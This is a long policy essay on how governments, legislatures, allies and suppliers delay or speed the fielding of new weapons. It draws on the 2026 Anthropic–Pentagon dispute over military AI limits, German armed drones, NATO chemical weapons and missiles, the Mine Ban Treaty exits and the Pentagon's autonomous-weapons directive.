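An American president can impose a delay alone, as Carter did with the neutron bomb, and can remove an obstacle just as abruptly. On 27 February 2026, Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and some agencies switched it off that day. Later that year he called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. Hindustan Times' *AI vs humans in battlefield* quotes him as saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

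Defence ministers settle most practical questions, such as how much testing a system needs and what a contract allows. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could no longer prohibit lawful military uses. But even he and Trump had to give the armed forces six months to replace Claude, because too many systems depended on it.

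A chancellor who governs in coalition has less freedom. Angela Merkel's defence ministers spent most of a decade arguing for armed drones but never had the votes to buy the weapons.

### A coalition partner in Germany

German forces flew unarmed Heron drones in Afghanistan from 2010, and the air force wanted drones that could also fire. An armed drone watching over a patrol could defend it at once, whereas soldiers under attack had to wait for a jet or helicopter, often an ally's. In 2012 Thomas de Maizière, the defence minister and a Christian Democrat, began to argue this publicly. Opponents pointed to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen and feared that people would kill more readily from behind a screen. A human pilot would have controlled every shot, so these were not autonomous weapons, though some opponents expected them to lead to such weapons.

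The Social Democrats joined Merkel's government in December 2013, and the coalition agreement promised a careful study of the legal and ethical questions before Germany bought any combat drone. Ursula von der Leyen, the new defence minister, supported a drone that could carry weapons, and her ministry chose the Israeli Heron TP. In June 2017, three months before an election, the Social Democrats refused to approve the lease. The same parties formed another government after the election, and in 2018 they split the decision in two, much as Carter had done with the neutron bomb. Germany would lease the Heron TP, and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, would decide separately whether to arm it.

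The Social Democrats could block the missile purchase because German governments submit any defence contract worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee, and coalition partners promise not to outvote each other with the opposition's help. The Christian Democrats could not buy the missiles without risking the breakup of the government.

In 2020 Germany's defence ministry, under Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, held public discussions and sent the Bundestag its proposed rules for using armed drones. Fritz Felgentreu, the Social Democrats' defence spokesman, was ready to agree, but the party's leaders refused in December. Norbert Walter-Borjans, one of its two chairs, wanted more debate and argued that only a very thin line separated protecting soldiers from killing by joystick. Felgentreu resigned as spokesman.

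The request for more debate was hard to take at face value after seven years of study, particularly with an election due the following September. But behind it was a serious objection that once Germany had armed drones to protect patrols, only its own rules would stop a later government from using them for other kinds of attack.

Germany's Social Democrats gave way on armed drones three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, though people often credit the invasion with ending the delay. They won the 2021 election, and in November they agreed with the Greens and the Free Democrats to allow armed drones during that parliament, under binding rules and to protect soldiers abroad. The Free Democrats had supported the weapons for years, and the Social Democrats were about to take over the defence ministry. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Three days later Olaf Scholz, the new chancellor, told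 the Bundestag that Germany would press ahead with armed Herons, and in April a Bundestag committee approved the weapons.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably led Germany to decide within weeks to arm its drones, which it had promised to do sometime in the next four years. The invasion did much less to strengthen the original military argument, since a large, slow drone suited to guarding patrols would not last long against Russian air defences. The Social Democrats' delay preserved the option to arm the drones, but by the time it ended, German soldiers had already left Afghanistan, where the air force had wanted armed drones to protect them.

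### What Congress can refuse to fund

Congress has the same power over money, which it used to stop anti-satellite tests and to make Carter certify any production of the neutron bomb. It can also delay new weapons by keeping old ones in service. Steckler reports that the Air Force tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and use the money for a drone better able to survive jamming. The appropriations committees repeatedly refused because they were unsatisfied with the plans to replace the Global Hawk.

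Legislators can block only what they know about and vote on. Most missed the neutron bomb even though it was in the budget. An AI model can reach troops as an update to software they already use. Replicator, the Biden administration's plan to buy thousands of cheap drones quickly, had no separate budget line and drew on money Congress had already given the services. In October 2025 Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to route all communication with Congress through a single office, which probably makes it harder for members to learn of a new capability in time to object.

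### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the military permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and could not technically enforce these terms, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

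In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. From December, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged many drafts. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

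Hegseth argued that elected leaders and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael added a practical worry, saying in a sworn declaration that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. Lin found no evidence that the company had wanted any role in operations beyond its terms of use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

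Amodei agreed that the military, not a company, makes military decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". One exception was autonomous weapons, because he considered Claude too unreliable for a use where a mistake could be grave. The other was surveillance, where he thought AI made things possible that existing law had not anticipated.

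The reliability argument is the better of the two, because a developer knows things about how its model fails that a buyer may not. But that knowledge justifies a warning more easily than a permanent ban, and a ministry could reasonably ask to test the claim itself. On surveillance, Amodei was asking a company to fill a gap that Congress had left. Voters can't remove a chief executive, so Hegseth had a point, but it was mainly a reason to buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which suggests he wasn't seeking a veto.

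The offer was less generous than it sounds, because the Pentagon had no other supplier ready. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Michael admitting that the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model. That reliance gave Anthropic its power to impose a delay.

### The designation and the courts

Trump's announcement came more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products.

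Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second. In its order of 8 April, the court weighed one company's financial losses against judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Since the second designation remained in force, the department could continue removing Claude.

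On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no basis for calling it a saboteur. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes the different results partly to differences between the laws. The law in Lin's case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the other covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. The majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive conduct, and warned that otherwise the government could exclude any contractor that enforced lawful terms officials disliked.

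The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The Washington majority noted that the department had tolerated Amodei's public warnings about AI for years and acted only when he refused its contract terms. Lin relied on signs that nobody feared sabotage, including Michael's friendly email and the government's continuing talks about using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Both could be right, because the refusal seems to have set off the dispute and the penalty went well beyond what was necessary to change suppliers.

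On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither case could have delayed an autonomous weapon, because the judges were deciding how the government may treat a company that refuses. Lin accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked. Courts can undo a penalty, which matters to the next company that considers refusing, but Anthropic won its California case outright and still did not get its military business back.

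### OpenAI takes the contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, conceded the deal could look "rushed, sloppy and opportunistic". The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash After Pentagon AI Deal* reports that about 100 OpenAI employees and 871 at Google signed a statement supporting Anthropic's position. It also reports that OpenAI reportedly lost more than 1.5 million subscribers in 48 hours. Altman told staff they would have no say in operations.

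Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, then announced that the company would not supply the National Security Agency or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies "for now", because AI might make new kinds of legal surveillance possible. Amodei had a similar worry. The pause did not cover the rest of the Pentagon, and by September military users of the Maven targeting system were working with new versions of ChatGPT.

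In July OpenAI published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look very similar to the ones it had expelled Anthropic over. But Steckler says OpenAI and Google signed without the guardrails Anthropic demanded, and both OpenAI and the Pentagon say the agreement covers "all lawful purposes". The difference may be who decides whether a use crosses the line. In a memo to his employees, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor's contract.

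### How long the refusal lasted

The dates give a rough measure of what one unwilling supplier can do to a government in a hurry.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on GenAI.mil begin, autumn 2025 | Hegseth's deadline, 27 February 2026 | About five months |
| Break with Anthropic, 27 February | OpenAI announces its agreement | Hours |
| Break with Anthropic, 27 February | About 90 percent of classified work moved, 10 September | 195 days |
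| Removal order, 5 March | End of the 180 days allowed, 1 September | Missed by at least nine days |

The Pentagon took about a year from the first talks to replace a supplier that would not accept its terms, but the actual delay was shorter because it kept using Claude in the meantime, including in the war with Iran. Vincent reports that the department had moved Maven to other models months before September. The facts in Lin's order include no autonomous weapon that was waiting for Claude. The department lacked permission for two uses, and possibly nobody was yet ready for either, so Anthropic's refusal may not have delayed the fielding of an autonomous weapon at all.

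The next refusal by a supplier will probably matter even less, because the Pentagon now has agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Suppliers acting together could hold out longer, as the employees who signed the statement may have hoped, but a ministry can also run models that anyone can download.

Anthropic survived its refusal, although it puts its losses at billions of dollars. It went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two limits in Lin's account. A company with so many other customers can survive losing the Pentagon's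 business, unlike a firm that makes only missiles.

### Delay that nobody chose

Replacing Claude was quick by the Pentagon's standards. In 2012 the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to build the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter it urgently wanted. The aircraft flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and decided to get rid of it in 2024. In his Carnegie study, Steckler uses cases like this to explain why the American military is slow to adopt AI even when its leaders demand it. He identifies eight kinds of obstacle: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight.

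The Pentagon's Replicator program ran into several of these obstacles at once, though nobody involved wanted a delay. It was supposed to field several thousand drones by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds, most of them a model that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. The military services supplied the money, so they insisted on their usual contracts and had their own committee choose the aircraft. One office was then responsible for the main drone's aircraft and another for its munition. American factories could not have built the drones in large numbers anyway.

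Governments can field new weapons quickly. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps 15 employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025 to build a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian one, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, draws on interviews and his own service, and most of his examples are physical drones. He does not estimate how many months each obstacle adds, so his study is better evidence that the delays exist than of how long they last. Software faces some obstacles too, though fewer. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, mainly because staff could not build agents there or connect the model to their email.

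A government that wants to wait would be taking a risk if it relied on this slowness. Steckler expects a major war with a power such as China to remove most of the obstacles, so the delay would end just when leaders were most frightened and had the least time to think. In Ukraine, testing and approving unmanned systems used to take one to two years, and officials cut that to as little as two weeks.

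### Officers who have to use it

The armed services can rarely forbid a weapon, but they can leave it unused. For years the US Army paired its Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, which took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, partly because officers won promotion by reporting success. The warship captain who put off an AI update made a similar choice on a smaller scale.

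Some senior officers have publicly urged care. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that the military must be "very careful" about how it brings AI into the use of lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but only if people were confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Melissa Johnson, the command's chief buyer, described AI as a way to improve operators' judgment, not replace it. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's wartime commander-in-chief, uses AI almost everywhere, but he also warned in 2025 that it makes mistakes. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

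None of these officers asked for a ban, and better technology could meet Bradley's condition. Officers may also approve the use of AI-enabled weapons they do not trust, as Paul Lushenko, an Army officer and scholar, reported in 2023 after surveying officers at American war colleges. A minister who expects the services to hold back a system they distrust may find that they complain about it but use it anyway.

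### Voters and a rival's weapons

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters simply ask about them. In a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 percent opposed the weapons and 26 percent supported them. An Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, found that about three in five people across 28 countries were opposed.

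Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, suspected that such answers depended on the question. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he reported two experiments in which he gave different groups of Americans different information before asking for their views. People who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. People were also much more willing to use the weapons if that would protect American troops.

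An online experiment cannot show how people would vote, and few of Horowitz's respondents had seen the weapons they were judging in use. But the effect fits two real cases. American opinion turned against the neutron bomb after a year of publicity about what it would do to people, and German politicians won support for armed drones by talking about protecting soldiers.

Voters seldom decide such questions directly. They influence them through parties that fear losing elections, as the Social Democrats may have in 2017 and 2020, or as customers, like the people who deleted ChatGPT. If Horowitz is right, public opposition is a weak basis for a long delay when a rival is arming. An official who wants to end the delay can change many people's minds by saying that the rival is already building the weapon, which most people can't check.

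## How do allies affect a delay?

A government that has won support at home for its decision may still have to persuade its allies. Allies may have to host the weapon, may rely on it for protection, may have forces that must work with it, and may supply or buy it. Having to host a weapon tends to make allies favour waiting, while the other three roles more often make them favour fielding it.

A country that hosts an ally's weapon bears most of the political burden. Protesters gather at its bases and an enemy has a new reason to strike its territory, while the whole alliance shares the benefit. Each potential host would therefore prefer that another country go first, as West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt did with the neutron bomb. The weapon's owner can avoid this problem by keeping it at home until a crisis.

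If the United States postpones fielding military AI that a rival already has, a country that depends on American forces will be uneasy and may ask for reassurance or start its own programme. This pushes the United States towards fielding. The protected country, however, can more easily delay its own weapons because the United States has promised to fight for it.

Allies' need to work together can favour waiting at first and fielding later. Suppose Lapwing's owner has an ally whose patrol boats use the same strait. The owner has a good reason to hold Lapwing back until those boats carry equipment that identifies them to the drones. Once the owner fields Lapwing, an ally without the equipment must keep its boats out of the strait or risk losing them.

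Arms trade usually encourages governments to field weapons, since foreign orders lower the price of each one and make the programme harder to cancel. But a country that buys abroad loses some control over timing, because the seller may stop supplying it or may change the product before the buyer has decided whether it wants the change.

### Nerve gas and the allies' consent

In 1969 President Nixon declared a moratorium on producing lethal chemical weapons, but American forces kept the nerve gas they already had. The Nation's *The Binary Nerve Gas Shell Game* (1986) connects the moratorium with growing criticism of American use of chemicals in Vietnam. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* (1983), a paper in favour of resuming production, the halt was meant to clear the way for negotiations.

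By the 1980s the US Army wanted binary shells, which were safer to store than ready-mixed nerve gas, but Congress refused Reagan the money for several years. Supporters of the shells replied that the US moratorium on production had achieved nothing. The Association of the United States Army's *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser* made this argument, noting that the Soviets had continued to make and stockpile chemical weapons. NATO estimated the Soviet stock at about 300,000 tons. Russia later declared about 40,000, so the estimate was probably far too high, but nobody in Washington could have proved that at the time.

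Many members of Congress thought it pointless to make the chemical shells if the Europeans would never allow them on their territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Ministers Back U.S. Chemical Arms Plan*. Congress therefore made the funding depend on NATO. *The Debate on Binary Chemical Weapons in Belgium* (Zanders, 1992) reports that the House of Representatives voted in June 1985 to require formal approval by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, and that House and Senate negotiators dropped this requirement in July. Because the Council acts by consensus, one determined government could have used the requirement to block production indefinitely.

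In December Congress settled on three conditions. The Council had to adopt a "force goal" calling for binary weapons, the United States had to draw up a plan with NATO's supreme commander for deploying them in an emergency, and it had to consult the allies about that plan.

A force goal is a target that NATO sets for one member's forces in a two-year planning cycle. No member could veto another member's goal. Norway, Denmark, Luxembourg, Iceland, Greece and the Netherlands objected, and later said they had told Weinberger to inform Congress that they absolutely rejected new chemical weapons. The allies' representatives still adopted the goals on 15 May 1986, and their defence ministers "noted" this a week later.

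The Reagan administration also asked less of the allies than Carter had. It planned to store the shells in the United States and send them to Europe only in a crisis, so no ally had to host them in peacetime. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, even gained something, since Reagan agreed that month to remove the old American chemical weapons from West Germany by 1992.

On 29 July Reagan certified to Congress that the Council had adopted the force goal, in a letter published by the Reagan Library (1986). A White House statement of the same day, also in the Reagan Library, named the Defence Planning Committee instead. The discrepancy had an innocent explanation. The committee had handled all force planning since France left NATO's military structure, as a British minister had told Parliament two weeks earlier (Hansard, 1986). But Congress had named the Council, which had not taken the decision.

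The allies' consent was also weak. Britain backed the goal, but Lord Trefgarne, a defence minister, told Parliament in November that it had "entered into no commitment", according to Hansard. Belgian ministers approved the goal in secret on 25 April, and some left the meeting without realising that the decision was final. On 14 May the Belgian defence minister told a parliamentary committee about the decision, and the government nearly fell as a result.

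Belgium refused to take the weapons in peacetime and reserved the right to decide for itself in a crisis. Zanders asks whether a government would have had time to exercise that right. The shells could deter a chemical attack only if they were already in Europe, so Belgian ministers would have had to decide at the first signs of an invasion.

A condition like the one Congress set can prolong a deferral because it lets legislators refuse to fund a weapon without opposing it outright, and every reluctant ally gives them another reason to refuse. But it also means the weapon's supporters know exactly what they have to obtain. Once NATO had adopted the force goal, members of Congress who had asked for allied approval found it hard to keep objecting, although six allies still opposed the weapon. Congress accepted an entry in a planning document, which was much easier to get than the public requests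 Carter had wanted.

American factories started making binary chemical shells in December 1987, 18 years after Nixon halted production. They stopped less than three years later, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons.

### Missiles unless the talks succeed

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, while offering to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. This became known as the dual-track decision. NATO governments wanted to counter the Soviet SS-20 missile. The idea of combining a deployment with an offer to the Soviet Union came from the neutron bomb bargain that Carter had rejected the year before.

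The decision was a form of conditional fielding. Unlike Carter's neutron bomb, the missiles would be fielded unless negotiations made them unnecessary, so the Soviets had to offer something to stop them. NATO's offer to negotiate did not delay the missiles, because engineers needed until 1983 to get them ready.

Schmidt again refused to be the only host on the European mainland. This time Italy agreed to take missiles too.

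| Host | Missiles planned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, 96 cruise missiles | Deployment began in November 1983 |
| Britain | 160 cruise missiles | Deployment began in November 1983 |
| Italy | 112 cruise missiles | In service from 1984 |
| Belgium | 48 cruise missiles | Deployment began in March 1985 |
| Netherlands | 48 cruise missiles | Agreed in November 1985, never deployed |

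Opponents had four years to organise before deployment. Women set up a protest camp outside the Greenham Common air base in England in 1981, and in October 1983 about 550,000 people marched in The Hague, in a country of 14 million. Schmidt lost office in 1982, and the following year his party turned against the missiles he had asked for. Kohl, his successor, supported them, and the Bundestag approved deployment on 22 November 1983 by 286 votes to 226. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks the next day.

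Belgium and the Netherlands hesitated longest. The Belgian government gave the American ambassador its written consent during the night of 14 March 1985, and American planes landed at the Florennes base the next day, before parliament could debate it. The Dutch government had deferred its decision in June 1984, announcing that it would take no missiles if the Soviet Union still had no more than 378 SS-20s on 1 November 1985, a condition that satellites could check. On that date the Soviets had 441, and the Dutch agreed to deploy.

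They never had to, because in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The treaty lasted until 2019.

Supporters of the dual-track decision regard the treaty as proof that the decision worked. They have a fair case, since Moscow refused in 1981 to scrap its missiles if the United States cancelled its planned deployment, but accepted much the same deal after the American missiles arrived. But the Soviet leadership had also changed. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and would accept inspections that his predecessors had refused, and nobody knows whether he would have scrapped the SS-20 without American missiles facing him. The talks did not prevent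 the deployment. If NATO had decided to field nothing until they succeeded, it would still have been waiting in 1983, four years before the treaty.

### When the threat grows

All these decisions involved weapons that governments were still considering fielding. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states had gone further by giving up anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. They had joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Convention), which forbids countries to make, keep, transfer or use these mines. Russia never joined, so their case tests whether restraint lasts when a neighbour that did not share it becomes more dangerous.

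The Mine Ban Treaty mostly did not hold on Russia's border. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it, saying that military threats had significantly increased and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland followed in April. The Baltic exits took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

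Finland gave the most specific military reasons for leaving the Ottawa mine ban treaty. Its armed forces concluded that mines would slow an attacker and reduce Finnish casualties, and that conscripts could easily learn to use them, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*. Parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave.

The treaty's withdrawal rule was meant to keep countries from abandoning the ban in wartime, but it also gave countries that feared war a reason to leave before they needed the mines. A country can leave six months after giving notice, unless it is in an armed conflict at that point, in which case it stays bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the other members rejected. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and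 Rogers, 2026) argues that the five countries left while they could still do so lawfully.

Allies also made it easier to leave the landmine treaty. *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty* (Guilbert, 2025) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines, and that the region should decide "in solidarity". Estonia therefore left largely for its neighbours' sake and kept the option open without using it. Lithuania, Finland and Poland do plan to make mines, and Poland has to start again because it had dismantled its whole stock by 2016.

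The strongest objection came from Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia. In the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Minister Eide on Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania, and Poland* (2025), Espen Barth Eide said disarmament treaties are "particularly relevant in times of conflict". Norway stayed in the treaty, but its choice was easier than Estonia's because it has only a short border with Russia and Eide could point to modern defences.

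Others doubt that the mines are useful at all. Tollefsen and Evans (2025), two specialists at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that drones, sensors and precise artillery can now close off ground without leaving explosives in it for decades. Mines that are supposed to destroy themselves often fail to. Mines also kill soldiers on the side that laid them. In Vietnam, one 11-kilometre Australian minefield killed 55 Australian troops. Tollefsen and Evans add that studies of the first 1,000 days of the war in Ukraine show no significant advantage from anti-personnel mines.

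That last point is weaker than it looks. They acknowledge that reports from Ukraine rarely separate anti-personnel mines from legal anti-vehicle mines. The other side's evidence has the same problem. Delval and Rogers cite the dense Russian minefields that helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive, but those contained both kinds. So five governments gave up a long-standing commitment for a weapon whose separate value nobody has measured well. They may still have been right to want every available means of slowing an invasion.

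More than 160 countries remain in the treaty, so the ban has not collapsed, but most of them do not face Russia. Of the six European NATO members that border Russia and had accepted the ban, only Norway kept to it.

### Software in a shared headquarters

NATO argued much less over buying an American AI system than it had over American warheads. On 25 March 2025 its communications agency finished buying a version of the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir. NATO's uses for it include planning, targeting and combining intelligence. NATO told DefenseScoop that the purchase took only six months from when it set out its requirement. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that the allies were then quarrelling with Washington over tariffs and Ukraine.

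By August 2025 NATO had deployed Maven across Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations, and was preparing to use it in exercises, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). Janes reports that it was already installed at headquarters in Belgium and the Netherlands. Forty years earlier, those two countries had struggled to decide whether to accept 48 missiles each. Maven required no new base and no convoys that protesters could block. Vice Admiral Morley, who described the installations, was still learning about the system while using it. He said NATO was only "at the foothills" of understanding what it could do and had to be careful with the data going in and out.

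A NATO member that wanted to wait could decline to buy Maven for its own army. But its officers also serve in NATO's shared headquarters, where plans and intelligence increasingly pass through Maven, and refusing to use it there would leave them less informed than their colleagues.

Using American software also makes allies depend on decisions made in Washington. The Pentagon replaced Claude in its own Maven system without needing any ally's agreement, and an American order cut off foreign users of two AI models. A smaller ministry could turn to a European developer such as Mistral or run a model that anyone can download, but it would need engineers and a tested replacement before it lost access to the American software.

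Allies can more easily differ from Washington on principles. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 initially signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign, while the American allies Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea did, as did Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. By late February the number of signatories had reached 40, compared with the more than 60 countries that endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024 (RSIS, 2026).

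Some of the governments that did not sign the declaration may have agreed with it. Several summit attendees said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). If so, an ally's reluctance can discourage others from even stating a preference for caution.

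The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, and thorough testing and training. Governments would share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security". None of the principles commits a government to hold a system back. Germany, for example, could sign the declaration in A Coruña while its officers were using Maven in Brunssum, and it would not be violating the declaration.

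An ally that wants to wait while the United States goes ahead has most influence when the Americans need its land, as they did for the cruise missiles, or when Congress asks for its consent. Neither applies to software that runs in an existing headquarters. The ally can still limit what its own officers do, for example by letting them use Maven for planning but not to propose targets. In a crisis it would have to decide whether to lift those limits. Belgium put off a similar decision about its own reservation in 1986, but its ministers would have had more time to make it, because the shells had to be shipped across the Atlantic.

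## What rules can hold back military AI today?

Most rules on military AI are ones that governments have written for themselves and can rewrite. For example, a defence ministry that lets its officers use Maven for planning but not for targeting can lift that limit at any time. The best-known rule, an American directive, sets out how officials approve an autonomous weapon but never requires them to refuse one.

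### The Pentagon's two reviews

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous weapons, unless exempt, to pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Each review requires the approval of three top officials. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

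| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
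| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and cyber protections are in place, and someone monitors for new causes of failure |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

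At the first review, the officials must also verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or request an operator's input if it cannot.

Any one of the three officials can block a weapon, but they all work for the department that wants it. As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael helps decide which autonomous weapons may enter development. He also negotiated with Anthropic over Claude.

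They apply the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. If Lapwing were an American weapon, two reviewers could disagree about it and both claim to be following the directive. One might be satisfied if an officer chose when to launch it into a strait that the navy had cleared of civilian ships, while the other might want somebody watching each attack and able to stop it.

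The directive also allows some risk of failure. Its glossary calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and leaves reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

The directive requires review but contains no ban. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive did not require a "human in the loop" either. If the reviewers refuse a weapon, the armed forces may not develop or field it, but nothing in the text stops them from submitting a better one. A refusal could therefore amount to a delay if funding for the engineers continues.

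### Exemptions and the waiver

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need senior review. Weapons that choose their own targets are also exempt if an operator can step in, they fire only at equipment, and they are used to defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, or to protect unmanned craft. Weapons used only for non-lethal, non-physical attacks on equipment are exempt too. All of these weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

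The defensive exemption makes sense because a crew with seconds to stop a volley of missiles cannot approve every shot. But it still carries risk. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook a British jet and an American jet for threats and killed three airmen.

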